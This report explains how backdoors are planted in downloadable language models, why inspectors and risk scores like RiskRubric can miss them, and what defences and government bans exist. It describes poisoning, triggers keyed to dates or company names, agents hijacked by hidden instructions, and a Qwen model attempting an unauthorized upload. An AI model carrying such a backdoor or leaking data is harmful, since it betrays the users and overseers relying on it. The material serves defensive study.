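Most of modern cryptography relies on the assumption that some calculations are infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved this, but few people expect it to be false.

### What the proofs don't show about language models

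These theorems show that undetectable backdoors exist, but not that every backdoor is undetectable. Microsoft's scanner, for example, found most of the backdoors in its developers' tests. In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues themselves thought that backdoors made by poisoning the training data could probably be detected, because earlier researchers had found statistical methods for spotting them.

The proof that covers an inspector who has the weights also depends on knowing what weights without a backdoor look like. In the 2022 networks, those weights are random numbers from a known distribution. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that nobody can write down such a distribution for a model trained in the ordinary way, so the proof doesn't apply to those models.

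Researchers have designed cryptographic backdoors for language models. One relies on obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can tell it from another scrambled program with the same behaviour. Bogdanov and colleagues call this design far from practical. In 2024, Draguns and colleagues published another, which builds the cryptography directly into the weights. An inspector can't set off that backdoor even with full access to the model, but *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that it isn't fully undetectable.

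*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who works only through the labels on poisoned examples can't get this kind of protection. The backdoor works on new inputs only if the model learns the rule that separates triggers from everything else. A defender with as many labelled examples could learn the same rule by running the same training, so a rule too hard for the defender to learn would also be too hard for the attacker's model.

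Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 as inputs. In the easy version, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was 512 or more. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the poisoned models distinguished triggers from other lists with 86–94% accuracy, and defenders with the same amount of data reached 85–93%. In the hard version, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers, and neither the models nor the defenders did better than guessing.

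The theorem applies only if the defender has examples of the trigger, and someone inspecting a new model has none. A trigger such as a long random password would be easy for a model to learn and practically impossible for an inspector to guess. Kaneko also tried a program that searches the poisoned model for likely triggers. This worked as well as having real examples when the trigger was one or two short strings, but most runs failed when it was a combination of ten. A state that controls the developer could also write a backdoor directly into the weights instead of using poisoned training examples.

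### Catching the trigger when it arrives

A user may not need to know whether a model has a backdoor if something can catch the trigger in time. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an honest model that answers yes or no.
2. Chance picks one input to be the trigger.
3. The attacker makes an altered model that gives the wrong answer to the trigger but differs from the honest one on at most a tiny share of inputs, ε.
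4. The defender receives either the honest model with a random input or the altered model with its trigger, and has to say which.

The defender can win by training many new models, each on a small random sample of the suspect model's answers. A small enough sample probably includes none of the altered answers, so a model trained on it learns the unaltered behaviour. The defender then runs the input in question through all the new models. If most of them give a different answer from the suspect model, the input is probably the trigger.

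The samples also have to be large enough to learn from. How large depends on the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs for which models of this type can produce every possible combination of answers. If the defender has unlimited computing power and takes enough votes, the proof gives:

*chance of a mistake < about 15 × VC dimension × ε*

With a VC dimension of 1,000 and one altered answer in 10 million, the defender is wrong less than 0.15% of the time. But the VC dimension tends to grow with the number of parameters, so for a large language model it is probably at least in the billions. The defender would need even more sample answers than that and would have to train a new model for every vote, so replacing the suspect model would be cheaper.

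Some types of model are much easier to defend than others. A decision tree answers by working through yes-or-no questions, and an exception for one rare input has to sit unusually deep in the tree, so the defender only has to count the questions the input went through. At the other extreme, Christiano and colleagues show that no efficient defence works for computer circuits in general if obfuscation is possible, because the attacker can scramble the circuit to hide the exception. Large neural networks are probably closer to circuits than to decision trees, though the paper doesn't establish this.

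The game is also easier for the defender than real life, where attackers choose their own triggers. Christiano and colleagues needed the random trigger because otherwise the attacker could swap the roles of the honest and altered models, and the defender could not tell which was which.

### Cleaning a model without finding the backdoor

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) explain in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* how a user might remove a backdoor without detecting it. They compare this to people washing their hands without first checking for germs.

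Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers but gets a random 15% of sums wrong. Suppose it works with the numbers 0 to 999 and starts again from 0 after 999. Instead of asking for 700 + 250 directly, the user picks a random number, say 391, and asks for three other sums:

*700 + 391 = 91*

*250 − 391 = 859*

*91 + 859 = 950*

All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³). If the user repeats this with 101 different random numbers and takes the most common result, that result will be right at least 99% of the time, even though the user never finds out which sums the program gets wrong.

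This works because addition has a known structure that lets the user replace one question with several random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for models whose correct answers are close to certain mathematical functions. If the correct answer is roughly a weighted sum of the inputs, for example, the user needs no training data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of inputs. They have no result for language models. Secure code and good summaries have no known structure of this kind, so there is no obvious way to break a request into random pieces and combine the answers.

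The 2022 paper describes a cruder method, which adds random noise to an input several times and averages the answers. This cancels out triggers that depend on very small changes, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can use a larger change.

Most companies would probably try further training first, but it only weakened the backdoors in Zhan and colleagues' experiments. In theory, an attacker can prevent training from having even that effect. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that anyone can convert a network into one of similar size that behaves identically but that standard training can't change. A company would notice if its new model couldn't learn anything, but an attacker could avoid that problem by protecting only the backdoor. Most natural versions of the signature backdoor already resist training in this way.

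### Training a new model on the old one's answers

A more drastic option is to replace the suspect weights through distillation, in which the suspect model (the teacher) helps train a new one (the student).

In July 2026 the American company CTGT tested whether a student model would also pick up its teacher's censorship. The teacher was DeepSeek V4 Flash, and the student was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model that CTGT was training to solve finance problems. CTGT's founder, Cyril Gorlla, writing as cgorlla, describes the study in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*.

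CTGT wrote 152 pairs of questions, one about a subject sensitive in China and the other about a similar subject elsewhere, such as the famine of the Great Leap Forward and the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four AI models scored the answers from 0 to 100. DeepSeek scored about 45 points lower on the Chinese subjects. Gorlla reports that every student stayed within 1 point of the original GPT-OSS. Penligent's *AI Model Distillation Safety*, a security company's account of the study, gives figures that imply the student that DeepSeek taught shifted by 1.8 points, but the shift was away from DeepSeek's censorship, so the conclusion is the same.

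This test was easy for the student model, GPT-OSS, to pass because its training data had nothing to do with China and DeepSeek wrote very little of it. According to Penligent, when GPT-OSS made a mistake in a finance problem, DeepSeek supplied a short hint, and GPT-OSS then trained on roughly the next 100 tokens of its own corrected work. The Llama model in which CrowdStrike found R1's biases had trained on R1's answers, so it had far more to copy.

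CTGT also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells distilled models and benefits if customers believe distillation is safe. Semafor reports, however, that CTGT doesn't use Chinese models in them. The company has published its questions and code, so others can repeat the test.

Even if the result holds up, **losing censorship does not prove that a backdoor would be lost too**. CTGT knew which questions brought out the censorship and could ask them before and after training, but a company worried about an unknown trigger can't run that test. CTGT also did not test whether the student's code was secure.

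There is also evidence that a student model can acquire traits from its teacher through data that seems unrelated to those traits, which researchers call subliminal learning. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model a preference, such as liking owls, and had it write lists of numbers. Students trained on the numbers acquired the same preference. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) explains that this worked only if teacher and student shared a base model, and that later researchers passed on backdoors the same way.

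DeepSeek and GPT-OSS have different base models, so CTGT expected its result. It is less clear whether a different base always protects the student. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between two 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo and Qwen. After training on numbers from an OLMo teacher with a preference for tigers, Qwen named tigers in 2.6% of its answers, down from 8.4%. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found transfer between much smaller models with different designs. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the effect as brittle, so subliminal learning would be an unreliable way to spread a backdoor on purpose.

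Whether a backdoor survives distillation also seems to depend on the method. The student can train on the text the teacher generates, or on the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token, which contain much more information. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), backdoors that made a model refuse requests passed only weakly through text but much more strongly through probabilities. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) reports that ordinary backdoors don't reliably survive training on probabilities, but that an attacker can design one that does.

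A company that wants to learn from a model it distrusts should therefore start from an unrelated base model and train it on text for a narrow task. It should also check that text, because a student model trained on insecure code will learn to write insecure code even if the text carries no hidden signal. The company may not need the distrusted model at all. In CTGT's experiment, GPT-OSS did about as well on the finance problems when it wrote its own hints as when DeepSeek wrote them, and CTGT released the self-taught version.

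### Limiting what a bad model can do

Ordinary security precautions help even if the weights contain a backdoor that no scanner could find. They protect the person running the model, but not anyone a criminal attacks with another copy of it.

The simplest precaution is to run the model on a machine with no network access, which stopped the upload in Cohere's test of Qwen. Cutting the connection also disables any backdoor that needs an outside server to recognise its trigger. Kaneko leaves such backdoors out of the proof because stopping them requires controlling the network.

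An offline model can still do harm through the work it produces. If it writes a program with a security hole and the company installs that program on a public website, the attacker can get in through the website. An offline model can also give slanted or false answers. Many agents need some internet access to search the web or download software. The company can restrict them to a short list of addresses, but an agent that can post to an approved site could leak data there.

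**Narrow permissions** limit what an agent can reach. An agent that fixes bugs in one program needs to read that program's files, but it rarely needs the company's passwords or permission to release the fixed program to customers. The company can also require a person to approve any step that is hard to undo, such as sending a payment or deleting a database.

Permissions don't stop an agent from misusing the access it needs for its job. An assistant that handles someone's email has to read private messages and send replies, so it is also able to leak those messages. People who approve dozens of steps a day may also stop checking them carefully.

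**Reviewing generated code** before anyone runs it is worthwhile with any model, since even the best ones often write insecure code. Automatic scanners catch many common mistakes, and a human reviewer can ask why a login page needs to contact an unfamiliar server. Reviewers can fix a flaw without knowing whether it was deliberate. Using the same model to check its own code is unreliable, because a backdoor could affect the check too. Subtle flaws may still get through, especially when an agent produces code faster than people can read it.

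Finally, the company can **test the model in the setting where it will work**, with its usual instructions, tools and kinds of files. A backdoor might respond to the company's name, which a general benchmark won't contain. The company can give the model the same tasks with the company's real name and with an invented one, then compare the results. It can also set the test machine's clock a year ahead, which would have exposed the date trigger in *SilentCall*, and leave fake passwords where the model can find them. If the model tries to send them anywhere, the company is warned without exposing any real passwords.

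Such tests can only cover conditions that the company thinks to try. They will miss a trigger that the attacker supplies later, such as a comment in a public software project that the agent reads months after the company approved the model.

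## How are downloadable models rated for risk now?

Most people who download a model don't test it themselves, so they rely on other people's tests. Government institutes have measured a few prominent models, security companies score models using automated tests, and developers publish documents about their own models. These sources can help users compare models, but none shows whether a model has a backdoor.

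### What government evaluators have measured

In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the results. One test measured agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, were 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on the American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole the user's login details. The summary gives only the ratio, so the actual rates could be 12% and 1%, for example, or 60% and 5%.

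CAISI also made openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's refusals. R1-0528 complied with 94% of the requests, and the American models with 8%. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones did.

CAISI ran the weights on its own machines, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The results therefore apply to downloaded copies as well as to DeepSeek's service, but DeepSeek has since replaced the models tested. Three of the four American models were closed, so users could not download them.

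The jailbreak result matters less for open-weight models because users can train the refusals away anyway. Newer models have the same weakness. *Security Stress Test*, from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, describes DeepSeek V4 Pro's safeguards as brittle.

When CAISI (2026) evaluated V4 Pro itself, the findings it published in May covered only capability and cost. CAISI gave the model nine benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. It then combined the results with a method that exam designers use to compare students who have answered questions of different difficulty:

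*chance of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))*

CAISI converts ability into points, and every 200 points triple the odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are higher by a factor of:

*3^(460 ÷ 200) ≈ 12.5*

If V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models.

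On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, which was then two months old. V4 Pro scored 90% on a public set of science questions and Opus scored 91%, but on CAISI's private programming test, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 60%. Developers can't prepare a model for questions they have never seen, so private tests are a useful check on the scores they publish.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda. It notes that an index from the independent firm Artificial Analysis shows a steady gap between the US and China, while CAISI's shows a growing one. The suspicion is reasonable, since the US Commerce Secretary used the 2025 results to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". But CAISI chose its benchmarks for V4 Pro before it saw the results. It also reported that V4 Pro cost less to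 run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests, which was awkward for American companies.

In July 2026, a few days before Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute tested how well the model could carry out cyberattacks. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests:

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at cyberattacks in June | Most capable models |
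|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher |
| Attacking a simulated company network in 32 steps | Step 17 on average | Step 11 | Step 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the network attack in one of ten attempts. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, though the simulated network had no active defenders. The model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. These results help a government judge what criminals could do with the model, but they are not much use to a company deciding whether the model is safe to run.

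The published findings from these three evaluations don't mention any search for backdoors. The hijacking test comes closest, because CAISI recorded whether agents stole login details. But CAISI wrote the malicious instructions itself, whereas a backdoor responds to a trigger the tester doesn't know. In a November report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that their behaviour and security can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect".

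### How RiskRubric grades a model

RiskRubric turns a model's test results into a score from 0 to 100 and a grade from A to F. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit that publishes security guidance for companies, launched it in September 2025 with the security company Noma. The companies Haize Labs and Harmonic Security also contributed. According to the CSA's *RiskRubric Overview* (2025), the partners score each model daily.

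Hugging Face's *Democratizing AI Safety with RiskRubric.ai* (2025) lists the tests, and Catteddu (2026), in *RiskRubric Updates*, gives the weight of each part of the score, which CSA calls a pillar. CSA announced new weights for version 2 in June 2026:

| Pillar | What the tests look at | Weight in version 1 | Weight in version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Documents about the training data and methods | 15% | 16% |
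| Reliability | Consistency and unusual inputs, in over 1,000 tests | 20% | 16% |
| Security | Jailbreaks and attempts to override the model's instructions, in over 200 tests | 25% | 20% |
| Privacy | Storage and leaks of personal data | 20% | 16% |
| Safety | Harmful content | 15% | 16% |
| Reputation | The vendor's track record | 5% | Removed |
| Excessive agency | Whether the system stays within its task | Not included | 16% |

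RiskRubric also scans the code that comes with a model, as model hubs do.

According to *RiskRubric* (Reavis, 2025), the scanner tests security by sending prompts designed to make the model ignore its restrictions or reveal its hidden instructions, and it keeps a transcript whenever one works. It checks for misinformation by comparing the model's answers with trusted references. To test privacy, it tries to get the model to output personal data and labels each leak by severity.

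The transcripts are probably more useful to a security team than the grade, because the team can see which attack worked and whether it would matter in its own product. At launch, however, the Cloud Security Alliance made only the main ratings free to browse and planned to offer the full test data to enterprise users.

In the first results, total scores ran from 47 to 94 with a median of 81, and 54% of models earned an A or a B. Hugging Face suggested that companies could set a minimum score, such as 75, for the models they buy or use. At least half of the rated models would have met a minimum of 75.

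Hugging Face also noticed that models with good security scores nearly always had good safety scores, and concluded that stronger security reduces harmful output. This may be true, but the scores could also rise and fall together because the two pillars overlap. A model that gives bomb-making instructions after a jailbreak could lose points for both security and safety, so the total would count one weakness twice.

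### How a good total can hide bad security

Suppose a model scores 30 for security and 90 for everything else. If the total is a simple weighted average, version 1 gives:

*0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 90 = 75*

The model does very badly on security but exactly meets the suggested minimum. Under version 2, where security counts for less, its total goes up:

*0.20 × 30 + 0.80 × 90 = 78*

A model that scored 0 for security and 100 for everything else would get an overall score of 75 under version 1 and 80 under version 2.

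Actual version 2 scores may differ from these. The Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric Scoring Methodology* (2026) describes a calculation based on how much harm an attack would do, how likely it is and how often it succeeds. Catteddu adds that CSA will adjust the scoring for different types of system. But any average, whatever its weights, lets good results in one area make up for bad results in another.

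A company can avoid this problem by setting a minimum score for each pillar as well as for the total. With a minimum of 75 for security, it would reject the model in the example. RiskRubric already lets users filter models by individual pillars, so this requires no new tests.

A model's total score is the same for every use, but the right minimum scores depend on what the company wants the model to do. An agent that reads customers' emails and can send replies needs a high security score, because any customer could try to hijack it. A model that summarises the company's own published reports and has access to nothing else could be safe enough with a much lower score.

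### Why a backdoor need not lower the score

RiskRubric tests how a model responds to the scanner's prompts. Suppose someone takes a clean model that scores 85 and adds a backdoor triggered only by a certain company's name. If none of the prompts contains that name and the attacker has preserved the model's ordinary behaviour, the poisoned copy will also score 85.

The score would hardly change even if the scanner used the name by luck. If the security pillar is simply the share of 200 tests that the model passes, one extra failure lowers it by half a point. The total under version 1 then falls by:

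*0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 points*

Even that assumes the scanner counts the planted behaviour as a failure. A test that checks whether the model reveals its hidden instructions would miss any insecure code the model also wrote.

An attacker's poisoned copy could score better than the honest developer's original, because part of the transparency score comes from documents about how the developer trained the model, and an attacker can write those. If detailed documents raised the copy's transparency score from 50 to 90, its total would rise by six points (0.15 × 40) under version 1. The documents could describe the original training accurately and omit the backdoor.

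Users also have to check that the grade applies to the files they have. A grade for Alibaba's own release of Qwen is not evidence about the compressed copies that other people upload.

### More scanners and a confidence index

The biggest change in version 2 is that several organisations will run the tests. Version 1 had a single scanner, so RiskRubric missed any risk that scanner couldn't detect. CSA will now set the method, and partners will use their own scanners. The first three are the Italian branch of the consulting firm Deloitte and two AI security companies, PointGuard AI and Tumeryk. Each partner has to keep its raw results for audit, get stable scores when it repeats a test, and disclose when it is rating its own product or an affiliate's.

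Version 2 will also publish a confidence index, based on how many different scanners contributed to a score. This makes sense for ordinary weaknesses. If each scanner has a 40% chance of finding a certain flaw and they work independently, the chance that at least one of three finds it is:

*1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78%*

If all three scanners used the same list of jailbreaks, the chance would stay close to 40%, so the variety of their tests matters more than the number of scanners.

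Even three scanners of this kind together have practically no chance of finding a backdoor whose trigger only the attacker knows. The confidence index would still go up, because three scanners had tested the model. A user could easily take "high confidence" to mean that the model is safe in general, when it covers only what the scanners tested.

Version 2 will rate not only models but also complete agents and MCP servers, which are programs that give models access to tools and data. This is sensible because an agent's permissions largely determine how much damage a bad model can do.

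CSA also replaced the reputation pillar with one for excessive agency because, according to Catteddu, reputation mixed up the vendor's track record with the model's behaviour. Users lose little from the change, since the old pillar could take at most five points from a disreputable vendor. The new pillar might catch behaviour like the Qwen model's attempted upload to Beijing, but that was so rare in Cohere's test that a scanner would probably miss it.

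CSA planned to launch the new platform in the third quarter of 2026, but as of early December it is unclear whether the platform has launched.

### Scores that reward popular models

Endor Labs, which sells security tools for open-source software, rates the models on Hugging Face differently. SecurityWeek's *New Scoring System Helps Secure the Open Source AI Model Supply Chain* describes its scores for security, activity, popularity and quality. The activity score reflects how busily people are developing a model, and the popularity score includes how often others download it.

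George Apostolopoulos, an engineer at Endor, told SecurityWeek that the main danger was models built to be malicious, and that these were most likely to be models with a low reputation. Judging models by reputation is a reasonable way to catch a new account with one strange upload, but it works less well against an attacker who can fake popularity or is willing to wait for it. The fake OpenAI release would have scored well on popularity, and Jia Tan's patient work on xz Utils would have raised the project's activity score.

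Popularity is even less help if a state works through the developer. Official releases from DeepSeek and Alibaba would probably score very well on activity and popularity whether or not the weights contained a backdoor.

SecurityWeek reports that Endor's security scans look for problems "including within the weights". This probably means malicious code hidden in the weight files, which the article mentions elsewhere, rather than behaviour the model has learned. The article concludes that a good Endor rating means a model is "otherwise trustworthy", but these four scores are not enough to support that.

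### What the raters sell

Nearly everyone who rates models commercially also sells products or services to people worried about the results. Endor sells supply-chain security. CSA is a non-profit, but it sells training and certificate exams, and most of its partners are security companies. Reavis, who runs CSA, says the scorecards help security teams decide where they need extra monitoring or filters, the kind of product those companies sell.

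Tumeryk, one of CSA's partners, also helped write the rules. Its chief executive co-wrote the concept paper for version 2, and the company helped develop the scoring method, according to *Tumeryk joins Cloud Security Alliance on AI risk scoring* (Tarre, 2026). Tumeryk then launched a test version of a product that scores AI systems under that method. It makes sense to consult experts who build scanners, but a company that helps define risk may favour the risks that its own product measures well.

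CSA's disclosure rule covers only part of this problem. A partner has to disclose when it rates its own product, but Catteddu's list of requirements doesn't include disclosing that a rated model's developer is a paying customer. The rule that partners must keep their raw results is a better safeguard, but only if outsiders can see those results.

### What developers publish about their own models

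A developer usually describes an open-weight model in a model card on the model's page on the hub. A good card covers how the developer trained the model, what the model is for and how it did in tests. The developer decides what to include, and many developers leave out safety. When DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, its documents did not mention any pre-release safety tests, as Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* points out. DeepSeek may have run tests without publishing them.

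The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Only nine models had results by launch day. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models, and the article doesn't account for the remaining 13.

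SemiAnalysis counted only specific findings about a named model, such as how often it resisted jailbreaks or leaked private data, and not general statements that a model had gone through safety training. The news site Arab 48 adds that SemiAnalysis did not apply a main model's results to its other sizes and versions. This makes the percentage look worse. If a company releases a model in eight sizes and thoroughly tests only the best one, the other seven count as having no results.

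The figure therefore measures what outsiders can check, not how much testing companies do. SemiAnalysis warns against using it to rank the companies by safety, partly because they name and count their versions differently. SemiAnalysis also gives no comparable figure for American developers, so the figure can't show that Chinese companies publish less than American ones. Still, even a generous count would probably leave most of these models without published results, and a user can't treat a missing result as evidence that a model is safe.

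Some recent disclosures are more specific. Moonshot removed data about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro to make the model less useful to hackers. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without these precautions. This comparison shows how much difference the precautions made. But K3.1 Pro was still better at hacking than the model it replaced, so the release gave attackers more help than they had before.

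Documents about training data would be more relevant to poisoning, but they often give little detail. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from Stanford University's research centre CRFM, gives DeepSeek 0 for explaining how it acquires its data. DeepSeek had said that the base version of V3 learned only from web pages and e-books, but that doesn't help anyone find 250 poisoned documents.

### DeepSeek's three levels

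On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy for deciding which models it will let people download. In July its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told investors that the company would open even its most powerful models, according to Аргументы и факты's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?* (2026). The new policy allows DeepSeek to keep some weights private.

DeepSeek will assess each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control. It compares the model with its competitors in each area and assigns a level. The business site Inc. Russia describes the levels as follows:

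| Level | How capable the model is in that area | What DeepSeek requires before releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Behind the best open-weight models | The standard checks |
| L2 | Equal to or better than the best open-weight models, but behind the best closed ones | A further risk assessment and approval by an internal ethics committee, possibly with a gradual release |
| L3 | Equal to or better than the best closed models | Evidence of a sufficient margin of safety |

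Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at cyberattacks in June, but was well behind the best closed models. If DeepSeek's policy had applied to Kimi K3, the model would have been rated L2 for cyberattacks, and Moonshot would have needed a committee's approval to release it. A model can also be rated L3 in one area while trailing its competitors overall.

DeepSeek will test models with its online service's protections switched off, as Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains. This is the right way to test an open-weight model, because people who download the weights don't get those protections. DeepSeek will also approve downloads and online access separately, so it could offer a model on its website without ever releasing the weights.

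The levels depend on what other companies have released, so they don't measure danger directly. If OpenAI published a stronger closed model, a DeepSeek model could drop from L3 to L2 without becoming less dangerous. If another developer released a very dangerous open-weight model, DeepSeek's next one might count as only L1. This is partly reasonable, since a model adds little risk when criminals can already download a better one. But if every developer reasoned this way, each release would make the next one easier to justify.

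DeepSeek also applies the policy to itself. Bnews' *DeepSeek công bố chính sách quản lý rủi ro AI* reports that the ethics committee will have at least seven members, who may include outside experts, and that DeepSeek will review the policy at least once a year. According to the Bulgarian news site Actualno, DeepSeek acknowledges that its limits for unacceptable risk are based mainly on expert judgement.

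The policy is meant to protect the public from people who misuse DeepSeek's models. It offers much less protection to a company worried about DeepSeek itself, because none of the four dangers is a backdoor planted by the developer. A model could be rated L1 in every area, pass all the checks and still write insecure code for one customer.

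## What have governments done to warn people off particular models?

Governments have told people not to use some models at all, so far mostly DeepSeek's. Some have advised against using DeepSeek, while others have banned it from officials' devices or stopped buying products that use it. Several of these measures cover only DeepSeek's app and website, so people can still run the downloaded weights, though news reports tend to call all of the measures "bans". In 2026 the United States also considered sanctions on Chinese developers and a rule requiring companies to disclose which Chinese models they use.

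### The Czech warning

In July 2025 the Czech cyber security agency, NÚKIB, warned against using DeepSeek's products on devices that connect to critical infrastructure and other important computer systems. It rated the threat "High" and judged it likely to very likely, according to bne IntelliNews' *Czech government bans DeepSeek in public administration* (2025). The government banned DeepSeek from public administration at the same time.

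NÚKIB gave three reasons for its warning: DeepSeek protects data poorly, collects enough information to identify its users, and is fully subject to China's legal and political system. These reasons mainly concern the data users send to DeepSeek, so the agency exempted the company's open models if people run them locally with no way to communicate with its servers. Under this exemption, a Czech power company could follow the advice and still run a DeepSeek model with a backdoor in its weights.

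NÚKIB's *Warning Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek* describes the models it exempts as having source code that is entirely "publicly available and analysable". Source code doesn't reveal what a model has learned, so its availability is less reassuring than it would be for ordinary software.

CSIRT-MU, a Czech university's security team, warns in *DeepSeek products pose a risk to university environments* that even a local model can send web requests and leak data unless network rules block the requests. This is a real danger when the model runs as an agent.

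### Bans on officials' devices

Australia acted earlier and used broader wording. On 4 February 2025, its Department of Home Affairs ordered federal government bodies to prevent the "access, use or installation" of DeepSeek products, applications and web services, according to the department's *Protective security directions under PSPF*.

The state of Victoria issued its own guideline to follow the federal order, and its *Direction on the use of DeepSeek products, applications and web services* defines "products" as anything that DeepSeek supplies "directly or indirectly". This could well include downloaded weights. On a plain reading, it covers DeepSeek's official release and probably also a compressed copy that someone else has uploaded.

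The department's stated reason doesn't apply to models run locally, though. InnovationAus' *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices* reports that the department's secretary, Stephanie Foster, cited DeepSeek's extensive data collection and the risk that a foreign government could access the data. A model on an Australian server with no internet connection sends no data to DeepSeek. An official who wants to run a model this way should still assume that the ban applies.

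In October 2025 Foster ordered government bodies to remove all applications and services on a central "deny list". Cyber Daily's *Home Affairs updates Protective Security Policy Framework* quotes Foster citing foreign interference, espionage and sabotage. Sabotage is a reason to worry about model weights wherever they run, but the order covered risky products in general and included no evidence about any model.

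South Korea's measures were narrower. Its foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked access to DeepSeek's service on government computers in February 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). Blocking DeepSeek's website does not stop anyone from downloading its models from Hugging Face.

### American rules on buying and using DeepSeek

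In late 2025 the US Congress put two bans into a single defence law. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, archived in AGORA's collection of AI laws, requires the Pentagon to remove "any artificial intelligence" that DeepSeek developed. Contractors can't use it for Pentagon work either, even on their own servers. The Pentagon can grant waivers for research, security testing and essential missions.

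The ban for intelligence agencies, in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*, covers only "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service". A file of model weights is arguably not an application or a service, so the ban is narrower for these agencies, even though they hold the most secrets. The Director of National Intelligence has since issued a separate order excluding DeepSeek's products and services, which probably closes much of this gap.

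The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) extended the restrictions to civilian agencies in an order that most accounts date to 24 July 2026, but did not publish it until 20 October. Agencies had 60 days from the date of the order to ask for exceptions, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026), so the deadline passed before the order was published.

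The DHS order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations" (IBTimes UK, *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems*, 2026). An agency using Rakuten AI 3.0, which is built on DeepSeek V3, would presumably have to remove it. It is less clear whether the order covers a Llama model trained on DeepSeek's answers.

**The reasons DHS gave are much narrower than the order itself.** Its privacy concerns are about "DeepSeek-hosted instances", where users' data may end up in China, according to the passages quoted in ITPro's *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*. Its only stated concern about the models is that they "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". The research it cited for this found flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app, which is not evidence about the weights. The Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence gave no reasons for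 their parallel orders, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026).

An agency can reasonably refuse software it can't check, especially when it can afford alternatives. But a private company would learn almost nothing from the order about whether DeepSeek V4 Pro is safe to run on its own machines.

Contractors have to check for DeepSeek in whatever they supply to civilian agencies or use in that work, including subcontractors' products. They have three business days to report any they find, according to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). DeepSeek is hard to find when a product's publisher doesn't name the underlying model.

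| Measure | Who has to follow it | App and hosted service | Weights run locally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech warning, July 2025 | Aimed at operators of important systems | Covered | Exempt if they can't contact DeepSeek's servers |
| South Korean blocks, February 2025 | Three ministries | Covered | Not covered |
| Australian direction, February 2025 | Federal government bodies | Covered | Probably covered |
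| US defence law, section 1532 | The Pentagon and its contractors | Covered | Covered |
| US defence law, section 6604 | Intelligence agencies | Covered | Probably not covered |
| DHS order, July 2026 | Civilian agencies and their contractors | Covered | Covered, along with products built on them |

All of these measures name DeepSeek and leave out Qwen and Kimi. In September 2026 Reuters reported that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

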